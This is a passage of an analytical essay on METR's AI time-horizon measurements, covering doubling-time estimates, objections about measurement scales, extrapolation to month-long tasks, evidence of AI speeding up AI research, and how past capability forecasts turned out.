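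Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. That is reasonable for the last step, but the step from o1 to GPT-5 is better evidence of a speed-up because both horizons are well inside the suite's range. That earlier step supports a doubling time since late 2024 of about four months much more strongly than one of three months.

### METR's update of November 2026

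In its February progress report, METR explained that the tasks that determined the original horizons had mostly taken contractors 8 hours or less. METR needed longer tasks to keep measuring the trend, because a lower bound such as Claude Mythos Preview's "at least 16 hours" barely constrains the fitted trend line.

Kinniment and colleagues responded with the update of 20 November, which focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. Its new suite, TH2, extends the scale with tasks that would take people far longer. The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days), which again means roughly tenfold growth a year.

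Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, says that AI is still improving exponentially on work that a program can check. It gives the original plot's doubling time as four months, which is close to the pace of recent years, but the 2025 paper's figure was nearly seven months.

The new doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR published in January, but this isn't good evidence of a slowdown because the task suite is different, METR has corrected the fit, and the series now includes newer agents. A better test would be to run the same agents from 2024 and 2025 on both suites and compare the two lines over the same dates.

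According to Newsroom America, the human times for the longest tasks are also estimated rather than measured. As with TH1.1's long tasks, estimates that are twice as long as they should be could make the newest horizons up to one doubling too long and hardly change the older ones. In the invented series, that error shortened the doubling time for the last three agents from 4.8 months to 4.

A shared error could also arise if the estimators judged length by how hard a task looks. Two tasks estimated at 50 and 100 hours might then take people about the same time. Nguyen and Fithian had recommended in October that readers interpret time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite grows to include longer tasks. These plots show whether tasks continue to get harder for AI as they take people longer. If the 100-hour tasks were no harder for agents than the 50-hour ones, the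 horizon could rise from 50 to 100 hours without any improvement in the agents. Kinniment and colleagues include a section of robustness checks, and appendices on estimating difficulty and diagnosing time horizons.

### Weaker results where judgement matters

METR also gave agents tasks that call for judgement, because AI research involves more than writing code that passes tests. In one task, agents designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that the researchers didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

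According to the same account, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that not one design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Both statements describe a real weakness, but the comparison with the bar also describes progress over a year.

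The way companies train models may partly explain this. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for success, has brought large gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is much harder to use when nobody can define success precisely or when success takes months to show, as when choosing a research direction. A doubling time measured on checkable tasks may therefore describe progress on the work that companies can most easily train models to do.

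Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. One difficulty is that a person can spend a week designing an evaluation and produce something useless, so the time taken is not a useful measure unless someone also judges the quality, and judges may disagree. Nobody can yet estimate a doubling time for evaluation design that can be compared with the 3.6 months for software.

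Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations and said the poor results on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Similarly, OpenAI reported the same week that its models did less well on its own researchers' tasks than on METR's original suite.

### Does the scale produce the exponential?

Some critics suspect that METR's exponential trend comes from its choice of scale. The METR employee's reply to *How to game the METR plot* can seem to concede this, because it traced the trend to steadily rising scores on tasks with evenly spread lengths.

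Suppose, for example, that an agent passes every task up to its horizon and fails every longer one, and that the best agent's horizon doubles each year. Two suites each have a hundred tasks. The first has ten tasks at each of ten lengths, doubling from 1 minute to 512 minutes. The second has one task at every multiple of 5 minutes up to 500 minutes.

| Year | Horizon | Score, lengths spread over doublings | Score, lengths spread over minutes |
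|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 minutes | 50% | 3% |
| 2 | 32 minutes | 60% | 6% |
| 3 | 64 minutes | 70% | 12% |
| 4 | 128 minutes | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 256 minutes | 90% | 51% |
| 6 | 512 minutes | 100% | 100% |

Each year the score rises by ten points on the first suite and roughly doubles on the second, so the scores alone would suggest steady progress in one case and explosive progress in the other. The horizons are the same in both, because a horizon is a task length and doesn't depend on how many tasks of each length the suite contains, as long as there are enough to locate it.

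The spread of task lengths therefore doesn't explain why agents' scores on METR's suite rose steadily. If agents had gained 18 minutes of horizon every year, their scores would have risen quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

### Lewis's objection to "accelerating"

Lewis raised a more fundamental objection in August 2026, arguing that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, so whether progress is accelerating depends on the axis chosen.

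A scale has equal intervals if a step of a given size means the same amount everywhere on it. Length in metres has equal intervals because the step from 1 metre to 2 is the same distance as the step from 9 to 10. Places in a race give only an order, so a difference of one place can mean a gap of a second between the first two runners and a minute between the next two. If a measure of capability also gives only an order, stretching one part of the scale and squeezing another loses no information, but it can turn steady progress into accelerating progress.

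The next table describes one invented series of agents in three ways. The last column assumes a slope of 0.6 per doubling, close to the average on METR's original suite.

| Release | 50% horizon | Gain in hours | Gain in doublings | Success on 4-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 hour | | | 23% |
| After 6 months | 2 hours | 1 | 1 | 35% |
| After 12 months | 4 hours | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| After 18 months | 8 hours | 4 | 1 | 65% |
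| After 24 months | 16 hours | 8 | 1 | 77% |

All three columns describe the same agents correctly, but progress looks different in each. It accelerates sharply when measured in hours and is steady when measured in doublings. The success rate on 4-hour tasks rises by 12 points, then 15, 15 and 12, so progress on that measure speeds up and later slows down.

This is a sound objection to inferring from a steeper line on METR's chart that AI capability itself is accelerating. Doublings aren't equal steps in difficulty either, at least in the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes.

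The reply to Lewis's argument is that human time has a meaning of its own. People can care about when agents will be able to complete 16-hour tasks without believing that the step from 1 hour to 2 equals the step from 8 to 16 in some deeper sense. A 16-hour task takes twice as much human labour as an 8-hour one, whatever the difference in difficulty for an agent. The statement "the horizon doubled every 207 days, and later every 89" is about the length of tasks, so changing the axis of a chart can't make it false. Points on an ordinary capability index have no such outside meaning, so the argument is harder to answer there.

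The reply succeeds for claims about task length, but it doesn't make length a measure of ability. Measuring how fast the underlying ability is growing still requires a scale for it, and the result can differ greatly from the doubling time. In Lee's figures, for example, the horizon doubled 3.3 times in the 21 months from GPT-4 to o1 and 4.2 times in the 14 months from o1 to Opus 4.6, almost twice as fast. But most of the first step lies in the flat stretch, so on a scale of AI difficulty the early progress shrinks and the speed-up is larger than on METR's chart.

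## Extrapolating beyond the tasks that have been measured

A trend in horizons becomes a forecast when someone extends it to a task length that no agent has reached. If the doubling time stays constant, the date follows from one formula:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / present horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings remaining. A common target is a working month, which Kwa and colleagues count as 167 hours. That is 10.4 times METR's lower bound of 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview's horizon, or 3.38 doublings away. The latest published horizon is longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, 2.06 doublings remain.

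| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a month | From 40 hours to a month |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (TH1.1, since 2024) | 300 days | 180 days |
| 110 days (November 2026 update) | 370 days | 230 days |
| 4 months | 410 days | 250 days |
| 207 days (2019 to early 2025) | 700 days | 430 days |

The extrapolation starts from the date the company releases the agent, not the date METR publishes its horizon. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the range for month-long tasks in the last column is March to November 2027.

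Every factor of two in the present horizon moves the date when the horizon reaches a month by one doubling time. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon is 20 hours, that date is 110 days later at the recent pace. The 2.3-fold shift that ErnestScribbler found for a systematic error in the human times moves it by about four and a half months. A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, which take a year at the recent pace and nearly two years at the pace of 2019 to 2025. When growth is fast, errors in the horizon change the forecast date less, which is why Kwa and colleagues were willing to project a trend whose individual points they distrusted.

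The formula also assumes that the trend keeps its shape, that the time a task takes humans still tracks how hard it is for AI when tasks last weeks or months, and that the suite resembles the work in question. More fundamentally, it assumes that the money, computing power and research effort behind AI keep growing.

### A small bend in the trend

The table starts from a time horizon of 40 hours, with the next doubling taking 3.6 months. It compares a constant doubling time with one that gets 10% shorter at each doubling and one that gets 10% longer.

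| Target horizon | Doubling time shrinks | Doubling time constant | Doubling time grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working month (167 hours) | 7.0 months | 7.4 months | 7.8 months |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 16 months | 20 months | 26 months |
| 125 working years | 26 months | 45 months | 84 months |

The three forecasts differ by less than four weeks for a horizon of one working month, and by almost five years for a horizon of 125 years. In the shrinking case, the waiting times add up to a finite total of 36 months (3.6 divided by 0.1), at which point the horizon becomes infinite.

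A forecaster therefore wants to know which way the trend bends, but a bend this small is barely detectable over the few doublings that recent agents cover. METR's trend also changed pace once, around 2024, so its having been straight before is not enough reason to assume that it will keep its present slope.

### Moss's joint model

In February 2026 Jonas Moss tested how much can be learned from METR's data about the shape of the trend. His reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits the agents' results and the trend over release dates together, while METR fits them in two separate steps. As in Nguyen and Fithian's fuller version, each task has its own difficulty, but Moss assumes that average difficulty rises by the same amount with every doubling of human time. The slope varies by task in his model and by agent in METR's.

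Fitting everything together in a joint model has an advantage for forecasting, because an agent whose ability is very uncertain has less influence on the trend. METR's line gives every horizon the same weight, however wide its interval.

Moss tried four trends in ability: a straight line, which means exponential growth in the horizon; a quadratic, which accelerates; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and an S-curve, which levels off. He compared them by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. The total scores, summed over thousands of results, differed by at most about six points, so he concluded that one can't tell from the data whether growth is exponential or faster. The dates below are his average forecasts. The last two columns give the dates for a month-long horizon at 80% success, first for tasks of typical difficulty and then for tasks picked at random.

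| Trend | One month, 50% | 125 years, 50% | One month, 80%, typical task | One month, 80%, random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | February 2028 | January 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| S-curve | almost never | almost never | almost never | almost never |

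At 50% success, the dates predicted by the first three trends are 10 months apart for a time horizon of one month and two and a half years apart for a horizon of 125 years. Moss chose 125 years because the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had connected it with fully automated coding. Each date also has a wide interval. For 125 years, the 95% interval runs from June 2031 to October 2033 on the straight line and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic.

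He also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. The estimated date stayed where his starting assumptions had put it, which means the data contained no information about it. The power-law fit did weakly favour acceleration, and he found no support for growth slower than exponential.

A METR researcher replied that horizon measurements go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that most of the alternatives would probably fit those early years badly. When Moss added the older suite's results, the scores were even closer, within about three points. But the pace visibly changes around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single smooth curve fits that change poorly. Moss didn't test a line with a break in it, which might have fitted the longer record better than any of the four.

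His dates look late compared with those in the first table in this section. His straight-line trend has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval from 3.7 to 5.1. At that rate, a horizon of five hours at the end of 2025 would reach 167 hours in autumn 2027, a year before his date. This is probably because he counts a month as about 720 hours of clock time instead of 167 hours of work, which adds two doublings. Comparing forecasts for "month-long tasks" requires checking which kind of month each one uses.

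The 80% horizons are so short because, in Moss's model, tasks of the same length vary very widely in difficulty. A sizable share of them are as hard for agents as ordinary tasks 22 times as long, and these lower the average success rate even on short tasks. For the best agent, his 80% horizon is about 110 minutes on typical tasks and 5 minutes on random ones, compared with METR's 42 minutes. The 22-fold gap between typical and random tasks is four and a half doublings, or about 19 months at his rate of growth, which is why the last two dates in the straight-line row are so far apart. Moss writes in his summary that the choice of definition shifts forecasts by no more than about a year, which is roughly true for the accelerating trends but not for the exponential one.

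Part of the spread probably comes from errors in the task lengths. The statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that, for tasks with both a staff estimate and measured times, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured average. This problem affects Moss's forecasts at 50% less, and his point about the shape of the trend doesn't depend on it.

### Tasks of weeks and months

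Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AI is roughly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, which nobody had predicted. If difficulty were also flat between 40 and 400 hours, the horizon would grow tenfold while agents barely improved, whereas an unusually steep rise in difficulty would slow the horizon's growth for a year or more even as agents improved a great deal. Results on one-week tasks can't rule out either possibility.

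According to the website AI Productivity, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026 but added that at such lengths "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". One reason is that a month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, many of which can run in parallel. METR leaves out work that anyone can trivially divide, but an agent that plans well could divide projects that look indivisible now, so extra length would add little difficulty for it.

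Dividing a project also creates new ways to fail. A month of work contains about 21 eight-hour tasks. If each has an 80% chance of success and one failure ruins the project, the project has a less than 1% chance of succeeding. If each has a 99% chance, the project's chance is 81%. An 80% success rate on each task matters much less if the agent can find and redo the tasks it failed. Success on month-long projects may therefore depend mostly on how well agents check their own work, a skill that short tasks test less.

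Timing people on month-long tasks costs so much that researchers will have to estimate most of the lengths. At the recent rate of progress, a threefold error in those estimates would shift the projected date for reaching a given time horizon by almost six months. Kinniment and colleagues refer to this problem in the title of METR's November update, which describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

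### From METR's suite to other work

A forecast about work outside the suite also needs the ratio between an agent's horizon on that work and its horizon on METR's tasks. If the ratio is constant, it only makes the forecast date later, as Naam accepts. He says the original AI 2027 forecast was more than 100 times above the real task lengths, but points out that a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which take about two years at 110 days each.

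A growing gap would distort extrapolations more than a constant one. Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on real work doubles every 7 months. After two years, the gap between them has grown more than ninefold, and the horizon on real work trails the benchmark horizon by a longer delay each year. OpenAI's published figures are consistent with either a constant or a growing gap.

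### An agent with no horizon

One argument for faster than exponential growth doesn't rely on data. An agent that could do everything a person can would have an infinite horizon compared with people's, because there would be no task length at which people succeed and it doesn't. A quantity that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if such an agent is ever going to exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. A weaker argument is that later doublings may be easier than earlier ones, because someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs to learn little to manage a two-month one.

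*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, used a line of this kind. The argument is sound if the horizon is the task length at which an agent's success curve crosses the human one. It doesn't apply to METR's 50% horizon, which was about an hour and a half for METR's own human baseliners. An agent exactly as good as the baseliners would have the same horizon, so METR's horizon can pass the human level without any unusual growth. The argument also doesn't give a date, because the acceleration could begin at a horizon of ten hours or ten years.

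### When AI speeds up AI research

The other argument for acceleration is that better agents help to build their successors. METR's investigators spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking for evidence of this and published a report on 5 November 2026. Its central measurement, given in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and it saw no significant bottleneck to further progress.

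Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's overall judgement that progress is about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence for the 80% figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

Naam's rule of thumb is that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. If that also held for Anthropic's version of the index, growth 1.9 times as fast would cut a doubling time of 4 months to about 2.1 months. METR's published horizons don't show growth that fast; their doubling time was 3.6 months in November. The fastest progress is in models that Anthropic hasn't released. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the acceleration is real, but he concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone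 could also be explained by one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

A one-off doubling of research speed would keep growth exponential but make it steeper. Growth becomes faster than exponential only if each generation of models speeds up research more than the last. METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing, but a single change of slope isn't enough to show that this will continue.

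There are other explanations for the change of slope. According to Naam, much of Anthropic's acceleration was the company catching up with the frontier. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding conflicts less with METR's than it seems to, because the spending covers researchers, data and computing power for experiments as well as training.

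Estimates of how much agents help researchers vary widely. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If a team with agents and 60% of its people does as much as the full team without them, the agents multiply each person's output by about 1.7. That is much closer to METR's twofold speed-up than to the Anthropic employees' estimate. Agents could make people 12 times as fast at writing code without speeding up their research as much, because experiments would still take just as long to finish.

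METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gave weaker results. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes six models trying to improve an already highly optimised entry, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR estimates that human contributors spend about $2,500 for each 1%, or roughly 4% for $10,000. These agents were therefore poor value on the kind of open-ended research that a feedback loop requires, though both the human cost and the gains are very uncertain, and later models may do better.

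Many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier after the report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) collects several statements. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, now thinks that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year", and that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

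Mowshowitz is a little more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028, and worries that some people now treat 2027 as the default. The public evidence is one company's index over one year, with the most important parts blacked out, so it supports his caution better than it supports the most alarmed statements.

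### What could slow the trend

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast growth since 2024 has a temporary cause. Companies had begun to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which had previously used only a small share of their computing power. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's compute, the company can scale it up fiftyfold while increasing total compute by only half. Once reinforcement learning uses half of the total, a further tenfold increase requires five and a half times as much compute overall. The post therefore predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

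METR's November update shows no slowdown yet, with horizons still growing about tenfold a year. The prediction also covered 2027, so it is still open. The mechanism is hard to dispute, but it slows the trend only if companies find no other way to improve their models. The post's author still considered a median of three years to artificial general intelligence reasonable at the time.

Spending on agents can't keep growing at its recent rate either. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. At that growth rate, the median would reach about $780,000 a day after twelve more months. Long before then, the company would have to decide which work was worth the cost. If larger budgets explain part of agents' success, some of the growth in what agents can do will slow when budgets grow more slowly.

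Companies and governments could also deliberately slow the trend, and a formula fitted to past horizons does not account for that possibility. In 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Kwa and colleagues projected in 2025 that horizons would pass one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Those dates haven't arrived, but the trend is well ahead of the projection. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours, so growth would have to slow to one doubling every 11 months for horizons to reach a working month as late as mid-2028. Kwa and colleagues called their extrapolation naive and warned that the tasks might not be realistic enough and that the trend might change.

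In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviews in March a forecast she had published in January. She had extended the long-run trend from Claude Opus 4.5's five hours, got somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year, and raised this to 24 in case growth had sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours. Three weeks after the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated 12 hours. She didn't take that number literally but concluded that her forecast was much too low.

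Other forecasts were too high. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls finding the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. Such progress might have meant an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes. In a discussion started by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a commenter noted that AI 2027's accelerating projection had the 80% horizon reaching 4 hours by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. The commenter doubted that any company would release a model eight times better that year, and no company did.

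| Forecast | Predicted horizon | Measured horizon | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207-day trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours | 6 times too short |
| Very fast progress in 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 3.5 times too long |
| AI 2027's accelerating line, 80% success | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | 27 minutes | 9 times too long |
| Cotra's median, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | about 40 hours by September | at least 1.7 times too short |
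| Moss's straight-line trend, February 2026 | 15 hours in September 2026 | about 40 hours | 2.7 times too short |

(The first and last predictions are calculated from the published trends, the last one assuming a 720-hour month.) Growth sped up, so the forecasts that extended a past exponential were too low. But it sped up later and less than the forecasts of a sharp acceleration in 2025 assumed, so those were too high.

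A forecast can be far off in task length but only slightly off in calendar time. AI 2027's line was nine times too high at the end of 2025, but Naam shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months later than in the AI 2027 scenario. The two figures come from different task suites, which probably exaggerates how quickly the gap closed. The scenario also has agents completing tasks of several months by November 2026.

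The record is short, and three of its five rows rely on the secondhand figure for GPT-6 Astra. If the true horizon is 20 hours, Cotra's January median still looks reasonable and Moss's trend is only slightly low. Cotra later forecast a horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. Starting from the secondhand figure, that would take another 1.3 doublings within four months of GPT-6 Astra's release, almost exactly the pace of one doubling every 89 days.

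### Why a horizon forecast is not a jobs forecast

Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticized readers in May 2025 for taking METR's paper as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most workers within five years. The essay argues that the paper contains little evidence on that question, except against the most aggressive forecasts. A month-long horizon in 2027 would be earlier than the paper projected, but it would be just as hard to infer from time horizons whether AI could replace workers.

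Suppose an agent succeeds at half of all eight-hour tasks, and a person needs an hour to check each result and eight hours to redo each failure. The person spends five hours per task on average and saves three. If the agent's success rate rises to 80%, the person spends 2.6 hours. But if checking takes four hours instead of one, the agent with a 50% success rate saves no time, even though its horizon is still eight hours. Checking takes longest on work that no program can check, and agents are also weakest on that work.

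Jobs also include work that no suite of separate tasks covers, such as deciding what to do next, persuading colleagues and taking responsibility for the result. If tasks that agents can do fill half of someone's week, even perfect agents that cost nothing would let that person do at most twice as much. Forecasting the effect on employment would require knowing how people in each occupation divide their time, how often agents succeed at each part, how much it costs to check the agents' work, and whether employers would respond to cheaper work by hiring fewer people or by ordering more of it.

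Employers would also be slow to learn how reliable an agent is on very long tasks. One person completes at most twelve month-long projects in a year, so a company that delegated all of them to an agent would have only twelve results to judge whether the agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time.
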